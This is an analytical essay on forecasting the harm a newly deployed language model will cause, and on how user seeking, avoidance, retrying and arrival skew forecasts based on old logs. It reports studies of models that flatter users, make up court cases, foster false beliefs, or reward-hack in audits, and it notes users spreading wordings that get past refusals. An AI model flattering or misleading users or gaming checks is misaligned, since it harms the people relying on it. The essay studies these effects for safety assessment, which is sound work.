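The forecast is too low if the new model gets more of the relevant requests than the old one did, and too high if it gets fewer. The direction of the error depends on whether users seek or avoid the behaviour and on whether the logs come from a model that had it.

| | The old model had the behaviour, and the new one shows it less | The old model lacked the behaviour, and the new one shows it more |
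|---|---|---|
| Users avoid it | Too low, because people who had left come back | Too high, because people leave |
| Users seek it | Too high, because people who came for it leave | Too low, because people come for it |

If a model often makes up court cases, lawyers notice and stop asking it about the law, so its logs contain few legal questions. If the next model makes up fewer cases, the lawyers return, and a forecast based on those logs underestimates the remaining errors. The forecast is too high if a model that makes up cases replaces a reliable one and lawyers leave, because it assumes they will keep asking as many questions as before.

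Flattery can attract users rather than driving them away, because many people like it. If a less flattering model replaces a flattering one, some of the people who came for the praise will leave, and a forecast that still counts their conversations will be too high. If the new model is the more flattering one, new people will come for the praise, and the forecast will be too low.

When users seek a behaviour that the old model refuses, its logs understate how often they would request it from a model that complied. Suppose 500 people would each make ten harmful requests a month if a model complied. The old model refuses, so each of them asks once and gives up, and the logs contain 500 requests instead of 5,000. If the new model responds harmfully to 20% of such requests, the forecast is 100 harmful responses a month, but the true figure will be 1,000 once all 500 people learn that it often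 complies. A developer may find even fewer than 500 requests in the logs, because those people have stopped asking by the second month and others never asked, having heard that the model refuses.

The new model's rate of the behaviour multiplies any change in use, so the error tends to be smaller in absolute terms when that rate is lower. Developers therefore have most reason to worry when they use a strict model's logs to forecast the harm from a more permissive one.

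The same behaviour can also drive some users away and attract others. If a service loses 1,000 conversations a day because of flattery and gains 1,000 others for the same reason, the total stays the same. But the new conversations probably include more requests for reassurance than the lost ones did, which changes the activity distribution.

### Leaving after a bad response

Suppose that 10,000 people each hold one conversation a day with a model for 30 days, and that 2% of conversations contain a bad output. Multiplying the 300,000 conversations by 2% predicts 6,000 bad outputs. If everyone leaves after their first one, nobody can receive more than one, so the total is the number of people who receive any at all:

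10,000 × (1 − 0.98^30) ≈ 4,545

The product is too high by about a third. The size of this error depends heavily on the rate:

| Share of conversations with a bad output | Forecast if nobody leaves | Total if everyone leaves after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 296 |
| 2% | 6,000 | 4,545 |
| 20% | 60,000 | 9,988 |

When the behaviour is rare, users leaving after a bad output hardly affects the total, because few people encounter one within the month. When the behaviour is common, the total can't exceed the number of users, because each leaves after one bad output. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% therefore only doubles the number of bad outputs, though nearly all users leave.

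People usually put up with some bad responses. If one user in ten leaves after each bad output, the total is about 5,829, which is 3% below the forecast. So at this rate, avoidance changes a month's total substantially only if it is both common and quick.

A developer who checks only the rate of bad outputs after release could miss the effect. In the 2% example, people hold about 227,000 conversations instead of 300,000, but 2% of them still contain a bad output, as forecast. The rate changes only if some users are more exposed than others. If half the users face a rate of 4% and the other half never see a bad output, the exposed users leave first. The total number of bad outputs then falls to about 3,531 and the measured rate drops to 1.5%, although the model responds to each person as before.

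Those 227,000 conversations are then a poor basis for the next forecast. Suppose the developer repairs the model, lowering the rate to 0.5%, and all 10,000 people come back for another month. Applying the new rate to the old logs gives a forecast of 1,136 bad outputs. About 1,396 occur, even if people again leave after their first, so the forecast is about a fifth too low.

### Retrying

Suppose that 1,000 people want an output that a model gives 1% of the time. If each asks once, the model produces it about 10 times. If each asks up to ten times and stops at the first success, the expected number is:

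1,000 × (1 − 0.99^10) ≈ 96

The rate is still 1% per request. The total rises because the 1,000 people now make about 9,562 requests between them.

Retrying matters when a developer makes a model stricter. Suppose the old model gave the output every time, so each person asked once and the logs contain 1,000 requests. If a new model gives the output for 1% of requests, the forecast would be 10 outputs, but the real number is 96 because people retry. The new model therefore reduces the harm by a factor of about ten, rather than the forecast factor of 100. If people had given up and left without asking, the forecast would have been too high, as in the table of directions.

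The error can also reverse when a model becomes more permissive. The strict model's logs contain 9,562 requests, many of them repeats. If a new model gives the output half the time, applying that rate to the logged requests gives an estimate of 4,781 harmful outputs. But if people still stop at their first success, there will be only about 999. That figure would be too low if people who get what they want come back for more.

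The figure of 96 also assumes that every try has the same independent 1% chance. Suppose instead that the model always gives the output to 10 of the people, because of how they word the request, and never to the other 990. The average rate is still 1%, but asking again with the same words doesn't change the result, so the total stays at 10. An assessor can't tell which case applies without knowing how much the rate varies between people.

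### Arriving

A model that produces a harmful output more often can also attract people who weren't asking for it before. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a month for such an output. The old model produces it for 1% of them, or 10 times a month, and the new model produces it for 5%. Based on the request volume in the old logs, we would expect 50 harmful outputs a month from the new model, but if word spreads and requests triple, there will be 150.

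Harm has risen by a factor of 15, but the forecast predicted a factor of only five. The missing factor of three is the growth in requests, so measuring rates more accurately would not have revealed it. It is also twice the typical error of about 1.5 in Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4.

Misuse forecasts are particularly vulnerable to this bias. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt. Their method is designed to forecast risk for different numbers of queries, so it can account for a tripling of requests if someone supplies the new number. It can't predict that number, and it doesn't cover people who change what they ask after seeing what works.

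### Experiments with flattering models

Most of the experimental evidence on users seeking a behaviour concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on disputes between people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read an AI response that either backed them or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

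In both experiments, people who got the sycophantic responses rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. The 13% is a difference between average ratings on a seven-point scale, so it doesn't mean they would use the model 13% more.

The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could come from people disliking being condemned. The effect might be smaller for a developer choosing between flattery and ordinary balanced advice.

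Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by adding a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people hold short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

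If three services with these styles started with equal numbers of users, and everyone then moved to their favourite, the sycophantic one would grow by 64%. It would then give 64% more flattering responses than a forecast based on the old user numbers. Few people compare chatbots like this, so real shifts are probably smaller and slower. Flattery can also put people off, as 45.4% of the participants preferred a less flattering version.

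In another of their studies, about 1,400 people took part for three weeks, and most of them discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot in twelve sessions. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. On average, those assigned the sycophantic chatbot favoured friends and family by 0.37 points less than those assigned the neutral one. If people acted on this inclination, the share of conversations seeking personal advice would grow. The study couldn't show whether they did, because the researchers had fixed the number of sessions.

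Users who like a model more don't necessarily use it more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective persona with an unmodified baseline and two levels of sycophancy. Participants rated the objective persona 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, and were less satisfied with it than with any of the others. Yet they had about as many exchanges with it per discussion (3.57) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28). Ratings for the baseline did not differ significantly from those for the sycophantic personas.

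That comparison covers only the length of a discussion, and people may have other reasons for coming back or not. Still, it is a reason not to convert a difference in ratings directly into a difference in use. The three papers make a good case that many people prefer flattery, but they do not show how much more people would use a model that flatters them.

### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

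Logs can show what people did outside an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied disempowerment potential in Claude.ai conversations, meaning the potential to leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Anthropic reports that in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000.

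Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when the text contained signs that a user had acted on the model's words or adopted its moral judgments, partly because users often expressed regret in those conversations. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

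Whether users avoid a harm seems to depend on whether they notice it. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message the model wrote has a reason to stop asking for such messages. But someone whom the model has led to believe that the police are following them may think it has helped.

The ratings are limited evidence that users seek the behaviour. People who rate conversations are a small, self-selected group, and because a rating covers the whole conversation, a user may have been rating something else in it. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful response.

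They also report that in nearly all the conversations flagged for distorted value judgments, users sought the model's verdict with questions such as "am I wrong". These questions steer the conversation towards the behaviour, so they count as seeking it. However, the sample contains only conversations where the behaviour occurred. Many people may ask the same question and get a balanced answer, so the figure doesn't show how often seeking leads to harm.

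Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a topic was more popular in months when disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about it. Over about 14 months of rated conversations, the correlation was 0.92 for mental health and 0.83 for personal relationships, but −0.92 for software development. At first sight, people seem to seek the behaviour when discussing mental health or relationships and avoid it when writing code.

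I would be wrong to read the correlations that way, and so would an assessor, without ruling out a simpler explanation.

Over the 14 months, disempowerment potential became more common, the share of software conversations fell, and the shares of the high-risk topics rose. Two series that rise together will correlate strongly, and a rising series will correlate negatively with a falling one, even if neither affects the other.

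Sharma and colleagues also point out a problem with measuring a topic's popularity as its share of conversations. Suppose users have 100 conversations a month about relationships and 100 about code, and they dislike some new behaviour in both. If relationship conversations fall to 90 and coding conversations to 50, the share about relationships rises from 50% to 64%, so the topic looks more popular even though users discuss it less.

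The high-risk topics made up a growing share of the rated conversations, and the rate of disempowerment potential within them also rose. If the same was true of all traffic, a forecast that used current rates but old topic shares would have been too low, whatever caused the increase. The increase was gradual, with no jump when new models came out. Users may have slowly learned what a model will do, or the mix of users who rate conversations may have changed.

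### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer. Protests began within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work.

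Some people clearly sought a particular manner from the model. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users felt this way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger collection. About 57,000 of its posts fit the paper's themes, and 14.9% of those concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o. A larger collection gives a better picture of the protest, but it still leaves out users who didn't post.

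Lai refers to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, in which unhappy customers can either leave or stay and complain. Posts show how much users complain, but forecasting harm requires data on who leaves. Complaints may even fall as departures rise, since people who have already found another chatbot have less reason to campaign.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were again protesting before GPT-4o's final retirement, scheduled for February 13, 2026. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. A group that small could leave without visibly affecting ChatGPT's total traffic.

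The departure of GPT-4o's remaining users could still affect a rare harm. OpenAI had earlier estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, a group similar in size to GPT-4o's remaining users. The two percentages have different bases, and the groups may hardly overlap. But if many of GPT-4o's remaining users were emotionally dependent, their departure would sharply reduce conversations showing such dependence, and a forecast based on the old logs would be too high.

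OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o led it to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users who seek a behaviour can therefore change the conditional rates as well as the activity distribution, if the developer responds to their requests.

### A field experiment on toxic posts

We have to look to social media for a direct measurement of how users respond when a system shows them less harmful content. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, which replaced the personalised feed of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly selected posts. Another 6 million users kept the normal feed. Kalra measured toxic posts, meaning political posts that software rated as abusive, focusing on attacks on India's Muslim minority.

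| Outcome over one month | Effect of the random feed |
|---|---|
| Time on the platform | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Probability of sharing a toxic post after viewing it | +18% |

Assuming independence would produce two errors in a forecast of these results, one of which is to ignore changes in how much people use the platform. Users with the normal feed viewed an average of 247 posts a month, 19 of them toxic. The random feed lowered the toxic share of what people viewed by about 15%. An assessor who applied this new share to the old number of views would have forecast about 16 toxic posts per user. The actual number was about 14, because people used the platform less and viewed fewer posts of every kind.

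Views of toxic posts fell by 27%, but shares fell by only 20%. Users offset about a quarter of the expected reduction in shares by sharing a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw. Kalra concludes that people sought out posts that matched their tastes even when the feed no longer supplied them.

The two errors partly cancel. Someone who assumed the old number of views and the old sharing behaviour would have forecast a 15% fall in toxic shares, fairly close to the actual 20%. An assessor who checked only the fall in toxic shares could easily have concluded that users had not responded at all.

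(The totals imply that sharing per toxic view rose by about 10%, compared with the 18% in the table. The figures can differ because averaging a rate over users is not the same as dividing one total by another, which is the covariance problem again.)

The response was strongest among users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment. They viewed 49% fewer toxic posts and 23% fewer posts overall, but shared only 34% fewer toxic posts. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts were shown more of them, about 13 a month, up from 10, but did not share more. An average over all users would hide this difference.

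In a survey of more than 8,000 users, the people most affected reported spending more time on other platforms, so some of the harm probably moved there. This displaced harm doesn't matter for an estimate of one deployment's harm, but a regulator who wants to reduce harm overall should count it.

We can't apply these percentages to chatbots. The random feed removed everything the algorithm had learned users liked, including music and jokes, so much of the fall in use may have had nothing to do with toxic posts. Seeking may also be easier with a chatbot, because users ask it for what they want, whereas a feed mostly delivers content unasked. The experiment does show that users can offset part of a reduction in harmful content while using the service less.

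### The weak evidence on avoidance

None of these studies measures how many people leave a chatbot, or stop making a certain kind of request, because of a bad response. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest, since its participants could drop out. About 15.7% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete all the sessions, with no significant difference between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But the researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing, so someone who would have abandoned an annoying chatbot at home had a reason to continue.

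Users gave low ratings to conversations they regretted, which is another hint that users avoid the behaviour. The ratings don't show whether those users came back the next day, and they exclude people who left without rating anything.

Ordinary logs also don't record why someone stopped sending messages. The person may have finished a project, changed jobs or moved to a cheaper competitor. Comparing people who received a bad response with people who didn't helps only if the two groups were otherwise alike. They often won't be, because heavy users receive more bad responses and are also more likely to come back.

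Avoidance is probably strongest for faults that users can see at once, such as a refusal or code that doesn't run. It is probably weaker for flattery and false beliefs, which people may enjoy or fail to notice. An assessor should therefore be reluctant to lower an estimate of these harms by assuming that unhappy users will leave.

For rare harms, personal experience would drive away few people. With the same 10,000 daily users and the rate of 1 in 1,300 that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential for false beliefs, the forecast for a month is 231 such conversations if nobody leaves and 228 if every user who has one then leaves. Over a year, the figures are 2,808 and 2,449. News coverage could have a larger effect, because a single widely reported case can put off people who have never had a bad response.

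## Correcting for users' responses and setting bounds

An assessor who expects users to change their behavior in response to a new model can correct the forecast or give a range for it. The easiest methods need only the old logs and some assumptions, while the most informative ones require giving the model to real users and counting what happens.

### Reweighting to a forecast activity distribution

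The simplest correction keeps the new model's rates but replaces the old shares of use with the shares the assessor expects after release. Suppose that, in the first worked example, the assessor expects harmful requests to grow from 0.1% to 1% of messages and coding's share to fall by the same amount. The expected total then rises from 109 harmful outputs a day to about 199.

An assessor who has replayed a sample of old conversations can make the same correction by weighting each response:

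weight = forecast share of that kind of use / old share of that kind of use

Harmful requests then have a weight of 10, coding requests 0.98, and all others 1. This weighting adds noise, raising the relative error of the total from about 30% to 53%. A sample of 100,000 messages contains about 100 harmful requests, which produce one harmful response on average, and that response now counts as ten. The assessor can reduce this noise by replaying more harmful requests from the logs, since 10,000 of them would produce about 100 harmful responses.

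*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a method for when extra data aren't available. It was developed for advertisements on the search engine Bing, where nobody could rerun users' clicks. The method drops the observations with the largest weights and bounds what they could have contributed. If we drop the harmful requests from the example, the rest contribute about 99 harmful outputs per million messages. The dropped requests contribute between 0 and 10,000, because they make up 1% of forecast use and anywhere from none to all of them could produce harmful outputs. If an assessor could show that at most 5% of them do, the upper limit would fall to 500.

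More data of the same kind would not narrow that gap. New abilities are the extreme case, because reweighting the logs cannot add requests they don't contain. The assessor has to write those requests and guess how common they will be.

Bottou and colleagues tested reweighting on 22 million search pages, for which they had randomly varied the score an advertisement needed for a prominent place. They used these data to estimate the effect of lowering the required score by about 18%, and the estimates closely matched a live test. But they asked what would happen "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and they randomised individual page views so that no user would consistently see one version. The match therefore supports the reweighting calculation, but it isn't evidence that anyone can forecast how users will react.

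Reweighting also assumes that the rate within each kind of use stays the same when the users change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared collections of English prompts in WildChat using a similarity score, where values near 0 mean the collections are very different. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but only 0.05 between prompts from different places. They also trained small models on one group of users' prompts and tested them on another group's. These models lost 88% of comparisons with models trained on the second group's prompts.

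Those results concern wording and the quality of answers, so they don't show that rates of harm differ as much. They are still a good reason to measure those rates again when a service expands to a new country, instead of only changing the shares.

### A simple model of the response

An assessor who can't forecast the new shares can still ask how much users' responses might matter. As an illustration, suppose that the number of relevant requests is proportional to the rate of the behaviour raised to a power e:

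**total bad outputs ∝ rate^e × rate = rate^(1 + e)**

If e is 0, use doesn't depend on the rate, which is the independence assumption. When the rate rises, people make more of these requests if e is positive and fewer if it is negative.

| e | Requests, if the rate rises fivefold | Total bad outputs, if the rate rises fivefold | Total bad outputs, if the rate falls to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 0.2 | × 1 | × 1 |
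| −0.5 (avoidance) | × 0.45 | × 2.2 | × 0.45 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 5 | × 0.2 |
| 0.5 (seeking) | × 2.2 | × 11.2 | × 0.09 |

The labels in the table fit the usual cases, but e describes how the number of requests changes, not why. In the earlier example of people arriving, requests tripled after the rate rose fivefold, so e was about 0.7. In the retrying example, people wanted the output just as much, but e was about −0.5 because they made more requests when the model became stricter.

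No single value of e can hold over a very wide range of rates. With e at 0.5, a rise in the rate from one in a million to one in ten would multiply requests by 316, and there may not be that many people who want the output. With a negative e, requests would grow without limit as the rate approached zero. The model is most useful when it is applied to moderate changes in the rate of one behaviour, and only to the requests that can produce that behaviour.

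Estimating e from data is also hard, because a change that reduces toxic content can reduce use for other reasons. In Kalra's experiment with a random feed, the toxic share of views fell by about 15% and total views fell by 14%, which would give an e of about 0.9. But much of the fall in use probably had other causes, so this figure can't be taken as a measure of users' taste for toxic posts.

Kalra also estimated a related exponent, which measures how much people's sharing of toxic posts depends on how many they see. The raw changes in views and shares give about 0.7. Kalra's model of user behaviour, which separates the influence of the feed from people's fixed tastes, gives 0.16. The estimate depends heavily on the method even in an experiment with 8 million users, so an assessor with only logs should report a range for e.

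### Releasing to a random share of users

A developer can measure how users respond to a new model by giving it to a random share of them while the rest keep the old one. The developer then counts bad outputs per user in both groups over the same weeks. Because the assignment is random, the news and the season should affect both groups alike.

The count has to include everyone in each group, even people who stopped using the service. Someone who has left adds zero bad outputs to the deployment's total, and leaving them out of the average would hide the effect of people avoiding the service.

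Suppose that the old model produces 2 bad outputs a month per 1,000 users and the new one produces 16, a ratio of 8. If replaying the old conversations showed only a fivefold rise in the rate, then:

users' response = 8 / 5 = 1.6

Users' behaviour has added 60% to the harm that the replay predicted. In the simple model, this corresponds to an e of about 0.3, which the developer can use as a starting point for its next forecast.

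The division isolates users' response only if the replay is accurate. For calculator hacking, where most of Williams and colleagues' error came from the replay environment, the developer would have mistaken that error for users' response. The developer can reduce this problem by replaying the new model on conversations from both groups, the same comparison that isolated the effect of the prefixes for GPT-5.4. It can then multiply the ratio of the two simulated rates by the change in messages per user to get users' response.

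*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) combined random assignment and replay in this way, though it measured quality instead of harm. In the study, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. Afterwards, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3.

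| Prompts written for | Images made by | Gain in similarity to the target picture |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |

Replaying old prompts on DALL-E 3 would have predicted only about half of the improvement over DALL-E 2. The rest came from people adapting to the better model, partly by writing prompts that were 24% longer. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, so tests on the older model would not have shown their advantage.

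The split is uncertain because the effect of adaptation was only moderately significant (p = 0.024). The experiment also required at least ten attempts and analysed the first ten, which held the amount of use nearly constant. It therefore measured changes in what people wrote, but not whether they would come back. Still, people adapted within a single session of at most 25 minutes, so developers shouldn't assume adaptation takes months.

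Measuring rare harms requires large groups of users. If a bad output occurs once in 100,000 messages and people send 100 messages a month, one user in 1,000 will receive one each month. To measure the ratio of bad outputs between the groups with a relative error of 10%, the developer needs about 200 bad outputs in each group, which takes 200,000 users per group for a month. It needs more users if a few people receive most of the bad outputs. Bottou and colleagues say that such experiments typically take a couple of months.

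### What a randomised release misses

A randomised release can't measure how many people the new behaviour would attract. Someone who signs up because of the new model is still assigned to a group at random. Newcomers therefore enlarge both groups in proportion, and a per-user comparison misses the growth. Bottou and colleagues faced a similar limit when they modelled how advertisers would react to a change. They could estimate the reactions of active advertisers, but not those of advertisers who had never bid and might start.

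In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a company can learn from a test group when both the group and the wider population react to its model. One of their examples is a navigation company that tries new route predictions in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. They derive limits on the model's error that depend on the size of the test group and the share of drivers who change their route. These limits assume that the test group started as a random sample of the population. A chatbot's existing users are not a random sample of everyone who might join, so the limits would not apply to newcomers.

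Users also tell each other what a model will do. If someone posts a wording that gets past the new model's refusals, most readers can't use it while only 1% of users have the model, but all of them can after a full release. Kalra changed the feeds of only 1% of the platform's users, partly to leave video makers' incentives unchanged. That made the comparison cleaner, but the experiment couldn't show what video makers would post if every feed changed. A developer could look for such effects by releasing the model to 1% of users in some randomly chosen regions and 50% in others. If users with the new model receive more bad outputs on average in the 50% regions, they are probably learning from each other how to get them.

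The ethical objection is that the developer exposes people to a harm it already suspects. Users in Kalra's experiment had consented only through the platform's terms of service, but the experiment reduced the average user's exposure to toxic posts. Such terms are a much weaker justification for giving people a model that may encourage delusions. A developer could reply that it was going to release the model to everyone, so releasing it to a few people first protects the rest. This defence is fair only if the developer would have released the model without the experiment and would stop the release after a bad result.

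For minor faults, a small release with a stopping rule fixed in advance seems reasonable. For severe harms, I would rely on replay and bounds and accept a wider range. The objection can also apply to the comparison group, because keeping people on the old model exposes them to avoidable harm if the new one is safer.

### Measuring again as use settles

Early results can miss slow learning by users, so the developer should repeat the comparison, for instance after one week, one month and six months. If the ratio of bad outputs per user is 5 in the first week, 6.5 after a month and 8 after six months, users are still responding, and a forecast based on the first week would be too low.

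A small random group should stay on the old model throughout, if that is safe. Without one, the developer can't tell whether a later rise in use comes from users learning about the model or from events that would have changed use anyway. The developer should also record changes to the system prompt and filters, because a drop in use caused by a new filter could look like users losing interest.

These later measurements come too late for the release decision, but they help the developer decide whether to restrict the model and provide evidence on e for the next model.

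### When a model changes the data it meets

Performative prediction deals with models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world by being spoken, as a promise does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher interest then makes default more likely.

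They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model θ. They then define the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average loss of model θ′ on data from D(θ)

If we use the judge's harm label as the loss, replaying old conversations with the new model estimates DPR(old, new). The developer wants DPR(new, new), the new model's harm rate on the use it will bring about. The difference between the two is the error from changes in the mix of use. The developer has to account for changes in the number of uses separately, because both quantities are averages.

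A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any available model on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises DPR(θ_stable, θ)

Retraining a stable model on its own data would return the same model. If a developer keeps retraining until the model stops changing, the logs come from the same model that will be in service next month. The developer can then combine those shares and rates without the independence assumption, provided the season and the news don't change how people use the model. The logs will no longer match the model in service once the developer deploys a new one.

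A stable model can still do a lot of harm. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a stable model may not have the lowest risk once we count its effect on the data. For example, a flattering model might attract users who like flattery and rate it higher than they would any alternative. If the developer trained on those ratings, the model would be stable, even though a more balanced model would attract different users and do less harm.

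Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without restricting how the data respond. Its result requires only that the learning method does nearly as well on average, over time, as the best fixed model. Neither result gives an upper bound on the harm the stable model does.

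The condition that small changes have small effects could in principle bound the forecast error, but the assessor would need to know how sensitive users are, which is unknown. A cruder bound is easier to apply. If at most 2% of messages change from one kind of use to another, and every rate lies between 0.00001 and 0.01, the prevalence can change by at most 0.02 × 0.00999, or about 200 in a million. In the first worked example, the total could then be as high as 309 instead of 109. This bound is loose because it assumes that all the changed messages go from coding to harmful requests, but it doesn't require a theory of why people change.

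### What a reported estimate should state

A reader can't judge a forecast of harm without knowing which assumptions went into it. A report should state:

- **The activity data:** where they came from, their dates, and which traffic they leave out. If the assessor reweighted them, the report should give the new shares and the reason for choosing them.
- **The judge's errors:** its sensitivity and false-positive rate on the new model's responses, and how many human labels these rest on.
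- **The range of e:** the values used for each kind of harm, and whether they come from an experiment or from judgement. Newcomers need a separate allowance if the range comes from a randomised release.
- **The interval:** the result at e = 0 with its statistical uncertainty, followed by the wider range when e varies.

The statistical interval should account for errors from earlier steps, such as uncertainty in the old shares. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, studied systems that retrain on data their earlier versions helped create, including a router that decides which responses a language-model system samples and later learns from. In a simulation with strong feedback, intervals that ignored errors from earlier rounds were too narrow, even after repeated retraining.

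Suppose the old model produces 20 bad outputs a day, and replay shows the rate rising fivefold, with a 95% interval from 4 to 6.2. At e = 0, the forecast is 100 a day, with an interval from 80 to 124. If e could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.5, the forecast ranges from 61 to 309. This range is not a 95% interval, because nobody knows how likely each value of e is. Even if the assessor replayed enough conversations to be certain of the fivefold rise, the forecast would still range from 72 to 224.

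## Extending the estimate to harms too rare to appear in a sample

Some harms are so rare that even a replay of 100,000 conversations will probably contain no example, but they can still matter in a large deployment. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that some events testers have almost no chance of observing will occur once the public uses a model. An assessor can learn more about these harms by sampling more heavily from risky conversations, or by extrapolating from requests that came close to producing a harmful response.

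### What a sample without failures shows

Suppose that an assessor replays 100,000 messages and finds no harmful responses. If the true rate is r and messages fail independently of one another, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^100,000. It falls to 5% when r is about 0.00003:

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

If a sample of 100,000 responses contains no harmful outputs, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. For a sample of n responses, the limit is about 3/n. A service with 1,000,000 messages a day could therefore still produce up to about 30 harmful outputs a day, or about 11,000 a year.

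The floor is higher if the judge misses harmful responses or if failures cluster. A judge that catches only a fifth of harmful responses raises it to 15 in 100,000. If the 100,000 messages come from 10,000 conversations, and each conversation goes wrong either throughout or not at all, the sample is only as informative as 10,000 independent messages, and the floor is 30 in 100,000.

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking takes more than one example. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, any of which they could miss by chance. These assumptions gave a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 responses, about seven times the threshold for a known behaviour in a sample of that size.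 They found nothing new, but a new misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur 28 times per million responses.

Williams and colleagues also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to replay about 30 million.

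### Sampling more from the risky part

In stratified sampling, the assessor divides the traffic into parts, samples each part separately, and weights each result by that part's share of the traffic. Suppose the rate of harmful responses is 0.001 for 1% of messages and 0.0000001 for the rest. The overall rate is then about 1 in 100,000. The table compares two ways of allocating a sample of 100,000 responses.

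| | Uniform sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the risky 1% | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Responses from the rest | 99,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected harmful responses from the risky 1% | 1 | 50 |
| Expected harmful responses from the rest | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Relative error of the overall rate | about 100% | about 20% |

Fifty harmful responses in the stratified sample don't mean that the overall rate is 50 in 100,000, because the sample contains far more risky messages than the traffic does. Reweighting corrects for this:

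0.01 × (50 / 50,000) + 0.99 × (0 / 50,000) = 0.00001

A uniform sample would need about 2.5 million responses to be as precise. The even split is also close to the best one, because for low rates the ideal number of samples from each part is proportional to its share of traffic times the square root of its rate, and here the two products are almost equal.

The method is weak on the other 99% of the traffic. If an assessor finds no failures in 50,000 responses from that part, the failure rate there could still be as high as 6 in 100,000, which is six times the whole estimate. Stratifying therefore makes the estimate more precise but does not lower the upper bound, unless the assessor has other evidence that ordinary messages are safe.

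The assessor also has to identify the risky part before seeing any responses, usually with a classifier that reads the users' messages. Suppose the classifier still selects 1% of the traffic, but it catches only half of the dangerous messages, and half of the messages it selects are harmless. The 50,000 responses sampled from the selected part now contain about 25 harmful ones, which contribute 0.000005 to the estimate. The missed messages are scattered through the rest of the traffic, where a sample of 50,000 responses has a 77% chance of containing no harmful ones, leaving the estimate at half the true rate. If one does turn up there, its weight of about 2 in 100,000 raises the estimate to two and a half times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but almost none of them is close to the true rate, as can happen with a badly chosen proposal in importance sampling.

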